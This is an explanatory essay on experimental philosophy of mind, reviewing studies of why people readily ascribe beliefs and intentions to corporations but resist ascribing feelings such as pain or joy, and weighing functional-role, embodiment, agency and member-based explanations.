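# Why people deny feelings to groups: the competing explanations

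## The pattern that needs explaining

People readily speak of a corporation as believing, wanting or intending something, but they resist speaking of it as feeling joy or pain. The business pages of any newspaper could print "Acme Corp. intends to release a new product this January," but they could print "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain" only as a joke. Yet both sentences ascribe a state of mind to something that has no brain. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers and psychologists have run experiments to find out how firm this difference is and where it comes from. These experiments study how people judge, which is a separate question from whether a corporation could in fact feel anything. People could be confident and agree with one another about that and still be wrong.

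Philosophers classify mental states by two properties. A state is intentional when it is about something, real or imaginary, as a belief that profits will rise is about profits. (The everyday sense of "intentional", meaning "on purpose", is narrower.) A state is phenomenal when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain or joy, and the everyday word for such a state is "feeling". In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, a review of the experimental work, Reuter notes that philosophers have treated beliefs as purely intentional, pains and moods as purely phenomenal, and desires and sensory experiences as both. Emotions are plausibly both too, since anger has a feel and is usually about something.

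A group agent is an organised group that people speak of as if the group itself believed, decided and acted. Corporations are the standard example, but people also find it useful to talk this way about governments, sports teams and university departments. Huebner (2008), in *Distributing cognition*, a doctoral thesis defending group minds, gives the example of Hewlett-Packard believing that it should respond to a deal between Dell and Google by making one with Yahoo. Anyone who knows the company believes this can predict much of what it will do next without knowing who attended which meeting.

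Adam Arico, Brian Fiala and Shaun Nichols tested whether people are speaking figuratively when they attribute mental states to groups, as they are when they say a thermostat thinks the room is colder than it is. They asked 67 participants to rate sentences from 1 (figurative) to 7 (literal), and Huebner prints their results. "Some corporations want lower taxes" averaged 6.12 and "Some millionaires want lower taxes" averaged 6.21, a difference well within chance. "Microsoft feels sad when it loses customers" averaged only 3.25. Participants therefore took talk of what corporations want about as literally as talk of what rich people want, but took the sentence about Microsoft's sadness much less literally. The result doesn't show whether they were thinking of the firm or the people in it.

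### Ten sentences about one company

A researcher can't simply ask people whether Acme is conscious, because people rarely use "conscious" in the sense philosophers care about. Reuter searched a large database of conversations between children and the adults who look after them. The children said "hurt" 4,348 times and "angry" 718 times. Being conscious came up once, when a nine-year-old was reading a story about a sick rabbit. Experimenters therefore ask about particular states that everyone has words for, and check whether the answers cluster.

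Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz did this for group agents in a 2008 paper. In their second study, they gave participants ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp. Five ascribed a phenomenal state to the company, and five ascribed an intentional state with no particular feel to it. Participants rated each sentence from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Much of the later research relies on this naturalness rating. In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, the philosophers Sytsma and Machery later gave the same ten sentences to 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh, using a scale with nearly the same labels. The table gives the mean ratings from both studies, with standard deviations (a measure of how much participants' ratings varied) for the replication.

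| "Acme Corp. …" | Kind of state | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|---|
| has just decided to adopt a new marketing plan | intentional | 6.6 | 6.2 (1.1) |
| wants to change its corporate image | intentional | 6.6 | 6.1 (1.2) |
| intends to release a new product this January | intentional | 6.3 | 6.5 (0.8) |
| believes that its profit margin will soon increase | intentional | 6.1 | 5.8 (1.2) |
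| knows that it can never compete with GenCorp in the pharmaceuticals market | intentional | 5.2 | 5.6 (1.5) |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | phenomenal | 4.7 | 4.0 (1.9) |
| is now experiencing great joy | phenomenal | 3.7 | 2.9 (1.7) |
| is now vividly imagining a purple square | phenomenal | 2.7 | 1.6 (1.1) |
| is getting depressed | phenomenal | 2.5 | 1.9 (1.1) |
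| is feeling excruciating pain | phenomenal | 2.1 | 1.6 (1.0) |

The original means in the table come from Huebner, who lists one for each mental state. The preprint of Sytsma and Machery's paper matches several of these means to the wrong sentences. For example, it lists 4.7 for joy, but Reuter confirms Huebner's figure of 3.7.

In both studies, every phenomenal sentence scored lower than the lowest-scoring intentional one. In the original study, the five intentional sentences averaged about 6.2 and the five phenomenal ones about 3.1. In the replication, the averages were 6.0 and 2.4, so the gap was wider. This matters because Sytsma and Machery wrote their paper to criticise Knobe and Prinz's conclusions. Their own data show the same pattern, though they dispute the explanation for it.

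"Weird" can mean false, unheard-of or badly put, so a mean of 2.1 doesn't show that participants held a considered view about corporate pain. Saying that anybody is imagining a purple square is also odd, and this study had no matching sentences about human beings to show how much of the oddness came from the sentence being about Acme.

The sudden urge is the most awkward item. Knobe and Prinz were surprised by its 4.7, ran it again with new participants, got 3.5 overall, and suspected that the first figure had been high by chance. It may have been, but the urge also scored highest of the phenomenal items in Pittsburgh, and it is the only one of the five with any business content. All five intentional sentences are about products, profits, image, markets or marketing. Some of the gap could therefore come from what the sentences are about, or from whether they are about anything, rather than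 from the feelings in them.

Ordinary writing about real companies is consistent with the ratings. Reuter reports that "Microsoft intends" and "Microsoft decides" occur frequently in collections of ordinary text, while phrases in which Microsoft feels happy or feels pain do not. This evidence has an advantage over the experiment because the writers weren't in a classroom being asked about weirdness, but it is weaker in that a phrase can be missing because writers never had a use for it.

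The split in the press is less clean than those searches suggest. In one newspaper sentence that Huebner collected, Microsoft fears that Google will become a kind of operating system for the internet, and in another a campaigner makes McDonald's angry. Most people would count fear and anger as feelings. But a reader can take "fears" here to mean little more than "expects, and would like to prevent", which keeps the intentional part of the emotion and drops the feel. If people read such sentences this way, they resist attributing the feel of an emotion to a group, not using emotion words for it.

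Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans. *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010), by Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian, reports a similar survey in the United States and Hong Kong. The gap also appeared in Hong Kong, but it was smaller, because participants there distinguished less between individuals and groups. Any explanation that treats the reluctance as a fixed feature of human thought has to allow for this difference.

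### The nation of China

The title of the Hong Kong paper refers to a thought experiment from 1978, and the experiments on Acme derive from it. The thought experiment was aimed at functionalism, the view that what makes a state a pain or a belief is its functional role, meaning what typically causes it, what behaviour it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. Block gives a toy version of this view in *Troubles with Functionalism*. Suppose that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and that worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functionalist who accepted this as the full story would say that being in pain is just being in a state with those causes and effects, no matter what material is involved.

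Block points out that someone could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states wired in just this way, and that it would feel no pain. A functionalist can dismiss this example because the toy theory leaves out nearly everything that pain does in a person, so Block needs an example of a system that includes all of it.

In Huebner's retelling, every citizen of China has a two-way radio connected to some of the other radios and to an artificial body that looks human from the outside. Each citizen follows one simple rule, such as sending a certain signal whenever a certain symbol appears on an overhead display. If everyone does this properly, then for an hour the nation goes through the same pattern of causes and effects as one person's mind. If functionalism is the complete truth about minds, the nation then has that person's mental states,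 including pains. Block thought this very hard to accept. There seems to be nothing it is like to be the nation of China.

Block allowed that there may be reason to say the whole system remembers something if one of the operators has put a certain sentence into storage. Elsewhere in the same paper, Block doubted that the system had any mental states at all, and Huebner goes through the conflicting passages. Block's considered position, which Block confirmed to Huebner, is that functionalism is right about most mental states but fails for feelings. This position anticipated the Acme pattern by thirty years. Knobe and Prinz wanted to know whether people who had never read any philosophy would judge the same way.

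Block's thought experiment kept the functional role the same as in a person and changed the physical make-up. If people still deny feelings in such a case, they can't be judging by function alone. Knobe and Prinz similarly concluded from their own results that ascriptions of feelings depend on a thing's physical make-up in a way that ascriptions of beliefs do not.

Unlike the nation of China, Acme was not described to participants as reproducing the inner workings of a person, and they had no reason to assume that it did. A corporation differs from a human being in both what it is made of and what it does, and either difference could equally well explain a low rating for "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain." This is the central point of Sytsma and Machery's objection, and it can't be answered with the ten sentences alone.

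### Four explanations and what they owe

At the end of 2008, Knobe described the findings in a Scientific American article, *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* He wrote that nobody had yet proposed a single theory to explain the whole pattern, but researchers have since proposed several.

According to the functional-role account, people ascribe a feeling to an entity only if they think something in it plays that feeling's role in guiding action. They deny pain to Acme because they see nothing in a corporation that does what pain does in a person, including making the person wince and cry out.

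According to the embodiment account, people ascribe feelings only to things with the right kind of body, whatever those things can do. A company like Acme has no flesh, so people would deny that it feels pain even if it had a state with exactly the same causes and effects as pain.

According to the AGENCY model, simple cues such as eyes, distinctive motion and responsive interaction lead a person to categorize something as an AGENT, and the person then tends to attribute mental states to it, including feelings. A corporation has no eyes and doesn't move, so it doesn't trigger this automatic response, and what people say about Acme has to come from slower reflection.

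Member-based accounts trace the reluctance to the people in the group. People who seem to be talking about a firm may really be talking about its staff, or they may think that a whole made of minds cannot itself feel. Knobe and Prinz favoured this second explanation after finding that participants would attribute happiness and sadness to an enchanted chair.

Each of these accounts can explain why people don't attribute pain to Acme. It is harder to explain why they do attribute beliefs to it. The functional-role account does this most easily, since corporate intentions plainly guide action. Once Acme intends to release a product in January, people book factories and hire staff. The embodiment account needs a reason why a body should matter for joy but not for belief, when every uncontroversial believer anyone has met had a body too. The difficulty is sharper for the AGENCY model, because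 the same cues are supposed to prompt both kinds of attribution. If those cues are missing, something else must lead people to attribute beliefs to Acme without also leading them to attribute feelings. Acme's members have both beliefs and feelings, so if "Acme believes" can be shorthand for what the managers believe, "Acme is depressed" ought to work as shorthand for a miserable workforce.

An explanation should also predict what change to the group would remove the reluctance. An ordinary corporation has human members and lacks a body, a face and pain behaviour, so almost any account of the reluctance will fit it. Researchers can tell the accounts apart only by changing one of these features and leaving the rest alone. On the functional-role account, ratings for feelings should rise if a company has a state that is set off by damage, interrupts its other business and drives it to protect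 itself. On the embodiment account, ratings should stay low until the group acquires the right kind of body. On the AGENCY model, a face and movements that respond to the onlooker should be enough, even with little behind them. If the members are the obstacle, ratings should rise when the group's parts have no minds, or when the sentence can't be understood as being about the parts. In each case the rating for "believes" should stay roughly the same. If it shifts too, the change has affected more than the reluctance about feelings.

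Such changes are difficult to make one at a time. A group that is given a body also gains behaviour, and probably a face. Even Block's nation of China has a human-looking body, so it isn't a clean test of embodiment. A collective of AI systems, meaning many agents or copies of a model that work together on shared goals with no single body, separates some of these features without imagined devices such as sorcery or a billion radios. It could coordinate action at least as closely as any firm while having no flesh and no face, and people may well disagree about whether its members have minds.

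## How much of the reluctance comes from the wording

Part of the gap in the Acme ratings may come from the wording of the sentences. All five intentional sentences say what the state is about, while "Acme Corp. is getting depressed" leaves the reader wondering what has gone wrong. The rival explanations only have to account for the gap that remains once the sentences match in details like this, so it's important to know how large that gap is before choosing between them.

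### Regret, with and without "feeling"

Knobe and Prinz saw two reasons why someone might reject "Acme Corp. is feeling upset". The person might think that a corporation can't be upset at all, or might accept that it can be upset and object only to the idea that it feels anything. Knobe and Prinz favored the second explanation and tested it in their fourth study.

Knobe and Prinz added a few sentences to the original ten, and gave some participants versions with the word "feeling" and others versions without it. In the results, which Sytsma and Machery reprint, "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1 on the 7-point naturalness scale, while "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged 2.8. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 5.3, and "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" averaged 1.9. Apparently people find it more natural to attribute an emotion to a company when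 the sentence doesn't include the word "feeling".

Unlike the original list, this comparison uses the same company and the same emotion in both sentences of each pair, so differences between companies and human beings can't explain the result. Sytsma and Machery, whose main complaint about the earlier study was that such differences could explain its result, accept that this comparison avoids the problem. But they noticed that the sentences without "feeling" mention a decision and a court ruling, while the sentences with "feeling" mention neither, so participants may have been reacting to the missing phrase.

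To test the effect of wording, researchers added a phrase saying what the emotion was about to the sentences with "feeling" and removed it from those without. The 51 Pittsburgh students who rerated the ten original Acme sentences also rated one of these two new sets. The original result reversed, with the "feeling" sentences now rated higher. "Acme Corporation is feeling regret about its recent decision" averaged 3.9, against 3.2 for "Acme Corporation regrets." The sentence with "feeling" upset about the court ruling also averaged 3.9, against 3.0 for "Acme Corporation is upset."

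Neither difference was statistically significant at the .05 level (p = .15 for regret and .059 for upset), but with about 25 people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A more basic problem is that the swap reverses the original mistake, so the sentences with "feeling" now have the extra phrase. "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a sentence, since "regrets" needs an object, and people would presumably rate it lower whoever the subject was.

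Between them, though, the two studies cover all four combinations for each emotion:

| Emotion and wording | Says what it is about | Doesn't say |
|---|---|---|
| regret, without "feeling" | 6.1 (original study) | 3.2 (swap) |
| regret, with "feeling" | 3.9 (swap) | 2.8 (original study) |
| upset, without "feeling" | 5.3 (original study) | 3.0 (swap) |
| upset, with "feeling" | 3.9 (swap) | 1.9 (original study) |

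The ratings don't favour either side. Saying what the emotion is about raises the rating in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. Adding "feeling" lowers it in every comparison, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. So leaving out what the emotion is about could have produced much, but not all, of Knobe and Prinz's result.

The comparison is rough because it is between two different groups of participants. The Pittsburgh students rated the phenomenal sentences on the original list lower than the other group did, which may explain part of the apparent effect of "feeling". Other evidence suggests that the word has little effect by itself. When Knobe and Prinz retested their sentence about a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising, "feeling" an urge averaged 3.9 and "experiencing" one averaged 2.9. Other participants in Pittsburgh rated "is depressed" and "is feeling depressed" almost identically after reading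 a story that redefined depression in business terms.

### Separating the word from the context

What the dispute needed was a single experiment with all the combinations in it, and with people as well as groups. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, supplied one. It varied three things independently: whether the sentence was about a group or an individual, whether it contained a word such as "feeling" or "experiencing", and whether it gave any context for the state. For McDonald's and a man called Donald, the sentences were:

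| Wording | Group | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| no "feeling", no context | McDonalds is upset. | Donald is upset. |
| "feeling", no context | McDonalds is feeling upset. | Donald is feeling upset. |
| no "feeling", context | McDonalds is upset about the court's recent ruling. | Donald is upset about the court's recent ruling. |
| "feeling", context | McDonalds is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling. | Donald is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling. |

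Arico wrote twelve such sets. The other groups included the Giants, a sorority, the F.B.I., a battalion and Cisco Systems, each matched with a named person. The Acme list lacked this comparison, which shows how odd each sentence sounds when it is about a person.

The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply 63 participants, 30 of whom rated groups and 33 individuals. The word "feeling" made no detectable difference, either in sentences without context (p = .20) or in sentences with it (p = .53). Adding context greatly raised the ratings for groups, both in sentences with "feeling" (t(28) = 3.39, p = .002) and in sentences without it (t(28) = 4.37, p < .001). For individuals, context had no detectable effect in either kind of sentence (p = .84 and p = .97, respectively).

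The gap between people and groups was therefore widest in the bare sentences, and context narrowed it. These tests don't show whether context closed it. The sample was also small, with 63 participants spread over four combinations of agent and context, so a modest effect of "feeling" could have gone undetected.

It is easy to read too much into the result about "feeling". Arico followed earlier studies in classifying sentences as phenomenal or nonphenomenal by whether they contained a word like "feeling" or "experiencing". This makes "The battalion is in excruciating pain" and "Jamba Juice had great joy" nonphenomenal, though excruciating pain and great joy are among the clearest examples of states that feel like something. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel suggested to Arico that sentences with and without such a word might both ascribe feelings, which would explain why participants treated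 them alike. Arico rejects that reading, but if Kriegel is right, the experiment shows that adding the word makes no difference and leaves open whether people resist ascribing feelings to groups.

There are independent reasons to distrust "feeling" as a marker. In a study of everyday language that Reuter describes, people tended to say that they "feel" a pain when it was mild and "have" one when it was intense. English speakers often use "feels" this way to describe how things seem, as when they say that a room feels cold. In another study Reuter reports, 70.2% of participants said that a wounded soldier who notices nothing until after the battle has a pain during the battle but doesn't feel it. Most of them evidently didn't take "pain" and "feeling of pain" to mean the same thing. "Acme is feeling upset" might then sound worse than "Acme is upset" because it is a vaguer report, or because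 it draws attention to what a state is like from inside, and we can't determine which from a naturalness rating.

Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, makes a similar but more general complaint, that researchers have picked everyday phrases that seem close to the philosophers' notion, but nobody has established which phrases ordinary people use for the felt side of a state. Wyrwa also writes that the difference Knobe and Prinz found between phenomenal and nonphenomenal states disappeared in later studies with corrected designs. That is a fair description of what happened to the word "feeling", but it is too strong for the gap between believing and being in pain, which none of these corrected designs compared.

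### Why context helps groups

The simplest explanation of the context effect is that context completes an unfinished sentence. People are normally upset about something, so a sentence that doesn't say what can seem incomplete. Some of Arico's sentences without context really are incomplete, such as "Canada's Travel Bureau is experiencing a sudden urge" and "The Art History Department is now strongly considering." On this explanation, the effect has little to do with minds, because context would improve any sentence with a missing part.

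However, it didn't improve the sentences about individuals, which is a problem for the repair reading because "Sasha is now strongly considering" is just as broken as its counterpart about the department. A defender of that reading could reply that most of the individual sentences, such as "Thomas was relieved", were fine already and had no room to rise. That may be so, and readers also have years of practice at guessing why a person might be relieved and much less at guessing why a board of trustees might be. But this reply changes the explanation from a point about grammar to one that also involves readers needing help to work out what relief would amount to in a board.

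On the other reading, the phrase "about the court's recent ruling" gives context that supplies part of the state's functional role. Readers learn what caused the state and can guess what McDonald's might do next, perhaps appeal or change its practices. Readers already know what being upset does in Donald, so the phrase adds little in his case. *Attribution functionalism*, a recent paper in *Mind & Language*, argues that people rely on this kind of information whenever they decide which mental states to attribute to something.

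In the original Acme list, "vividly imagining a purple square" scored far below the urge to pursue internet advertising. Both phrases name an object, but only the advertising is something a company can do anything about. The functional-role reading predicts this difference, while the repair reading, on which any object will complete the sentence, does not. Two sentences can't decide the matter, though, because imagining and having an urge are different states. A direct test would keep the emotion fixed and vary how useful the object is, comparing a company that is upset about a ruling with one that is upset about a sunset.

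Arico's contexts may have affected the ratings in other ways as well. In "The Giants were proud after they won the Super Bowl", the word "they" encourages readers to think of the players, and Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally understand such sentences to be about the members. Arico also considers the possibility that when a team wins the Super Bowl, people use "feeling proud" in a looser sense that can apply to the team. Arico prefers a different explanation but grants that the data fit this one. If people do use the phrase in this looser sense, higher ratings wouldn't mean that participants had credited the Giants with any feeling in the ordinary sense.

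### Who writes the sentences

In all of these studies, someone with a view about the answer wrote the test sentences. In *Experimenter Philosophy* (2012), Brent Strickland and Aysu Suben tested how much that matters, using the same question about groups. They recruited undergraduates to act as experimenters and randomly gave them one of two opposite hypotheses about which mental states people find it natural to ascribe to groups. The students then wrote their own sentences, some ascribing intentional states and some phenomenal ones, and people online rated how natural the sentences sounded.

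The pattern of ratings depended on which hypothesis the writers had received. Psychologists had long known that experimenters can influence participants face to face, for instance by tone of voice. Here the raters never met the experimenters, so the writers' expectations must have affected the ratings through the sentences they wrote. This can happen without anyone cheating, because there are many ways to ascribe joy to a company, some much sillier than others, and a writer who expects joy to sound silly will easily find the silly ones.

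The choice of sentences may have affected the earlier studies too. Knobe and Prinz expected phenomenal states to sound odd, and one of their five examples mentioned a purple square. Sytsma and Machery expected the extra phrase to matter more than the word "feeling", and one of their sentences without the phrase was "Acme Corporation regrets." Each team got the result it expected. Sytsma and Machery's replication of the ten-sentence study can't rule out this problem, because it reused the same ten sentences along with any bias in them. This doesn't show that the gap is an artefact, but the exact size of the gap in any one list deserves little weight, and agreement between lists written by different people with different aims deserves more.

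### The gap that is left

Some evidence suggests that the reluctance doesn't come only from awkward wording. The survey that Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian ran in the United States and Hong Kong used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were about a group or an individual, so any awkwardness in the rest of the sentence was the same in both. Huebner reports that they still reproduced Knobe and Prinz's original effect. At least one of their sentences included context: "Destiny's Child is feeling insecure after its poor performance last night." *The paradox of group mind* cites two further studies, by Rai and Diermeier and by Waytz and Young, as evidence that people credit groups with less mental capacity than individuals, and especially with less capacity to feel.

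The earlier survey about literal and figurative language supports the same conclusion. Participants took "Microsoft feels sad when it loses customers" far less literally than the sentence about corporations wanting lower taxes, even though the Microsoft sentence specifies what the sadness is about and losing customers is clearly a business concern.

The Pittsburgh data allow a rough estimate of how much wording contributes. On the original list, those students rated the intentional sentences an average of 3.6 points higher than the phenomenal ones. They rated feeling regret about a decision or feeling upset about a ruling at 3.9, only about 2.1 points below the intentional sentences. This suggests that giving an emotion a suitable object removes about two fifths of the original difference. The estimate could be well off, because it compares different emotions and rests on a couple of sentences,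 but the error would have to be large for no difference to remain.

For some emotions, little reluctance may remain when the sentence also leaves out the word "feeling". "Regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1 in the original study, the same as "believes that its profit margin will soon increase". Regret might be a special case, since companies often publish statements of regret and readers know that a lawyer may have drafted them. Being upset about a ruling is less formulaic, and it scored 5.3, slightly above the lowest-scoring intentional sentence. An explanation that people flatly refuse to ascribe emotions to groups would therefore predict more reluctance than the study found. People seem willing to accept the part of an emotion that consists in being for or against something, and to become more reluctant as a sentence gives less indication of what the group is for or against.

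An injury can cause pain, but the pain isn't about the injury in the way that regret is about a decision. The missing-object explanation therefore doesn't apply to "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain". Nothing is missing from that sentence, since it is good English when Steve replaces Acme, as in one of Arico's sentences.

A sentence about pain can still include a cause, as in Arico's "The battalion is in excruciating pain from the attack." But an attack could physically injure the soldiers in a battalion, so a high rating for that sentence would be weak evidence about companies. The nearest corporate example in the set is "Cisco Systems is exhausted after a rough day on the Stock Exchange", where "exhausted" is obviously a figure of speech. A better test would have people rate sentences about a company in pain from a fire at its main factory, the same company worried about the fire,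 and a person in pain from a burn. If adding the cause raised the rating for corporate pain about as much as a court ruling raises the rating for being upset, the low scores for pain would be due in large part to the missing cause. Otherwise, wording would have little to do with them.

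## Feelings as states that guide action

According to the functional-role account, someone who reads that a company is upset or in pain considers what would cause that state in a company, what the company would do because of it, and how it would combine with what the company already believes and wants. The sentence sounds natural if something about the company seems to fit that role, and weird if nothing does. People needn't do this deliberately, just as they don't consciously apply rules of grammar when they notice that a sentence is badly formed.

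Regret fits a company fairly well. Suppose a firm's new product fails, and the board concludes that the launch was a mistake. The firm withdraws the product, apologises to customers and is more cautious next time. Regret does much the same in a person, which would explain why "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1. Pain fits much less well. In a person, an injury causes pain, which crowds out other thoughts, makes the person cry out and guard the injured part, and produces a strong desire for it to stop. Someone who knows only that Acme is a corporation can't easily say what in Acme would work that way.

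### Defining pain by its place in a theory

The American philosopher David Lewis gave this idea an exact form in the 1960s and 1970s. He treated everyday psychology as a theory made up of platitudes about the mind, such as that injuries hurt and that people in pain want it to stop. Using these platitudes as definitions can be circular, because they explain mental states in terms of one another. For example, pain is partly defined as something that tends to cause worry, and worry as something that pain tends to cause. Lewis avoided this circularity by defining all the mental words at once.

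Block's toy theory of skin damage, pain and worry is a convenient example. Lewis's method is to write the whole theory as one sentence, replace each mental word with a variable, and say that there are states that fit the pattern:

> y is in pain ⇔ ∃P ∃W [skin damage causes P, and P causes W and a cry of "ouch", and W causes a wrinkled brow, and y is in P]

In words, y is in pain if and only if there are two states, P and W, that have these causes and effects, and y is in state P. The full everyday theory is far longer, but the method is the same. If T is that theory with its mental words replaced by the variables x₁ to xₙ, and x₁ stands where "pain" used to be, then:

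> y is in pain ⇔ ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [T(x₁, …, xₙ) and y is in x₁]

No mental words remain to the right of the arrow, so the definition is no longer circular. It also doesn't say what y is made of. McLaughlin and Rose explain in *On the Matter of Robot Minds* (2018) that the definition needs only physical terms and neutral ones such as "cause" and "part", which people can use regardless of what they think minds are made of. Philosophers call the procedure Ramsification, after Frank Ramsey.

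This definition is hard for a group to meet. A fire alarm in Acme's warehouse isn't pain, even though damage sets it off, because Acme would also need a state that does what worry does, another that does what wanting relief does, and so on. Lewis didn't require a perfect fit, only that most of the platitudes hold. But the method doesn't determine which platitudes matter most, and a company can satisfy some of those about pain, such as that damage interrupts what one is doing, but not others, such as that pain makes one wince.

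### Evidence for a feeling and the feeling itself

Analytic functionalism is the view that ordinary mental words already mean what definitions like Lewis's say they mean. Mark Phelan, in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, treats this as a factual claim about how ordinary people think, one that experiments can support or undermine. Lewis also thought it could be tested like any other hypothesis about what words mean.

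Even if the claim is true, it doesn't settle what feelings are. Lewis thought that the state that fills pain's role in humans is a brain state, and that only science could establish this. People's ordinary concept of pain could also leave out something important about it.

A weaker claim is that people treat a feeling's role as evidence of the feeling, not as the feeling itself. In a comment on Phelan's post, Eric Thomson gave the example of a grandmother with a stomach ache. She may well know what usually causes stomach aches and what they make people do, but she thinks she has one because of how it feels. Phelan replied that people think of pain as physical damage and of the experience of pain as a state that represents such damage, so what a state represents matters as well as its role. Lewis's formula doesn't include representation, and Phelan calls the reply a suggestion, not a worked-out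 theory.

The difference affects what the experiments can show. If a state's role is only evidence of pain, other evidence could outweigh it, such as knowing that the thing is made of steel. If the role is what "pain" means, anyone who accepts that a thing has a state with exactly that role but denies that it is in pain misunderstands the word.

An explanation of why people are reluctant to ascribe feelings to groups needs only the claim that people won't ascribe a feeling where they see nothing playing its role. Analytic functionalism adds that people will ascribe the feeling wherever they do see something playing its role. If a robot acted hurt but people didn't ascribe pain to it, that would be a problem for analytic functionalism, but the weaker claim could still be true. However, the robot case would also show that people require something beyond the role, and that extra requirement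 might by itself explain their reluctance about Acme.

### Could Microsoft be depressed?

Knobe and Prinz expected the objection that corporations lack states with the right roles. They asked readers to suppose that Microsoft has a department that monitors cash flow. When cash runs low, this department warns the others, which stop their current projects and reflect on what they might have been doing wrong. They argued that the company's state would then have roughly the causes and effects that people associate with feeling depressed. They added that this state would be at least as similar to human depression as a corporation's intentions are to human intentions.

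The comparison with intentions is the hardest part of this argument to answer. A board meeting is very different from one person deciding, but people still say that Acme intends to release a product. If a loose resemblance is enough for people to attribute an intention to a company, it isn't obvious why it wouldn't be enough for them to attribute depression.

One of Sytsma and Machery's two replies was that people who read "Acme Corp. is getting depressed" are unlikely to imagine a department like this, and that their ratings depend on what they think Acme is like rather than what a company could be like.

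Their more important reply was that a role can be described abstractly or concretely. In the abstract, depression might be a slowdown after a setback that gives time to reconsider, which a company can have. A more concrete description would include lying awake, losing one's appetite and having headaches that don't respond to treatment. Sytsma and Machery took these symptoms from the first website in a search for "recognizing depression", because they wanted the popular idea of depression, not the psychiatric one. Their participants rated "Acme Corporation has insomnia" 2.0 on average, almost the same as "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" at 1.9.

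It still isn't clear why people would think of depression concretely and intentions abstractly. The functional-role account's best available answer is that an intention's main effect is the intended action. Companies release products, so an intention to release one can have its usual effect in a company. If this is right, "Acme Corp. intends to eat a burrito" should sound about as weird as "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain", even though intending to eat has no particular feel. A survey could easily test this.

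Sytsma and Machery tested the more basic claim that people consider many ordinary actions impossible for a company. They asked 22 students at the University of Pittsburgh to rate ten sentences about what Acme does or what happens to it, using the same 7-point naturalness scale. Suing GenCorp averaged 6.2, hiring a new head of marketing 6.6 and building a factory 6.7. Eating a burrito with hot sauce and being murdered during a mugging each averaged 1.2, and walking the dog averaged 1.7. The five sentences suited to companies averaged about 4.9 points more than the five suited to individuals, a larger gap than the 3.6 points between the intentional and phenomenal sentences in the same project.

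The study shows that participants can produce a gap like the original one without thinking about feelings, but not that they reject "Acme is experiencing great joy" because Acme can't smile or laugh. The embodiment account fits the ratings just as well, since eating a burrito takes a mouth and walking a dog usually takes legs. A more informative study would have participants judge how far a company could do what each feeling typically makes people do, and test whether those judgments predict the naturalness ratings for that feeling.

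### A midpoint answer about depression

Sytsma and Machery also tried a story that explicitly describes Acme as being in a state that plays the role of depression. A stockbroker called John tells investors that depression is a decrease in activity in response to a bad situation, which gives time to reflect on mistakes and change plans. He then says that Acme is in such a state, and describes the cash-flow department from the Microsoft example. He advises investors to wait before buying shares because, depending on the version, "Acme Corporation is depressed" or "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed."

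Forty-eight participants each rated one version. "Is depressed" averaged 4.1 and "is feeling depressed" averaged 4.0, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. Neither average differed significantly from the scale's midpoint of 4, labelled "intermediate".

Sytsma and Machery expected the definition to make "Acme Corporation is depressed" sound natural. When it didn't, they took this as evidence that people don't usually think of depression in terms of an abstract role. On their interpretation, participants thought John was redefining the word and varied in how willing they were to accept the new meaning.

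But the ratings were also about two points higher than the 1.9 that other Pittsburgh participants gave "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" without any story. The functional-role account predicts a rise when participants learn that something in Acme does part of what depression does. The embodiment account doesn't, because the story doesn't give Acme a body. So the midpoint ratings give the functional-role account some support, but only if an abstract role can make people more willing to attribute a feeling without being enough on its own.

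Even this support is weak, because the ratings could have risen for other reasons. John defines the word before using it, and financial writers already call markets and prices depressed when nobody is suffering. Participants may have been rating how natural it was for a stockbroker to talk like that. The experiment needed another version in which John gives the same definition and calls Acme depressed, but the company has no warnings and its projects carry on as usual. If participants still gave that version a 4, the rise would be due to the definition rather than the role.

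### A robot that behaves like a person

After these studies, Sytsma and Machery proposed using an individual as the test case instead of a group. It had to be able to behave as a person does when seeing something or feeling pain, but people couldn't automatically credit it with a human mind. An android like Data from *Star Trek* would be too human, so they chose a simple robot that doesn't look like a person.

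This robot, Jimmy, first appeared in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery, 2009). Participants read about either Jimmy or Timmy, an ordinary undergraduate who behaved in the same way in the stories. In the stories about seeing, Jimmy or Timmy had to pick out a coloured box. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* prints a slightly revised version in which Jimmy has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms, and moves the correct box to the door on several days in a row. The stories about pain involved an electric shock. Participants then rated whether Jimmy or Timmy saw red, or felt pain, on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

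| Participants | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain | Student saw red | Student felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without philosophical training | 5.15 | 2.54 | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| philosophers | 3.48 | 2.02 | 5.90 | 6.44 |

"Philosophers" here includes people who had majored or were majoring in philosophy. They tended to deny that the robot, Jimmy, saw red or felt pain, as one would expect if they counted both as conscious experiences. People without philosophical training mostly agreed that Jimmy saw red but denied that it felt pain, and their average answers to the two questions differed by more than a standard deviation.

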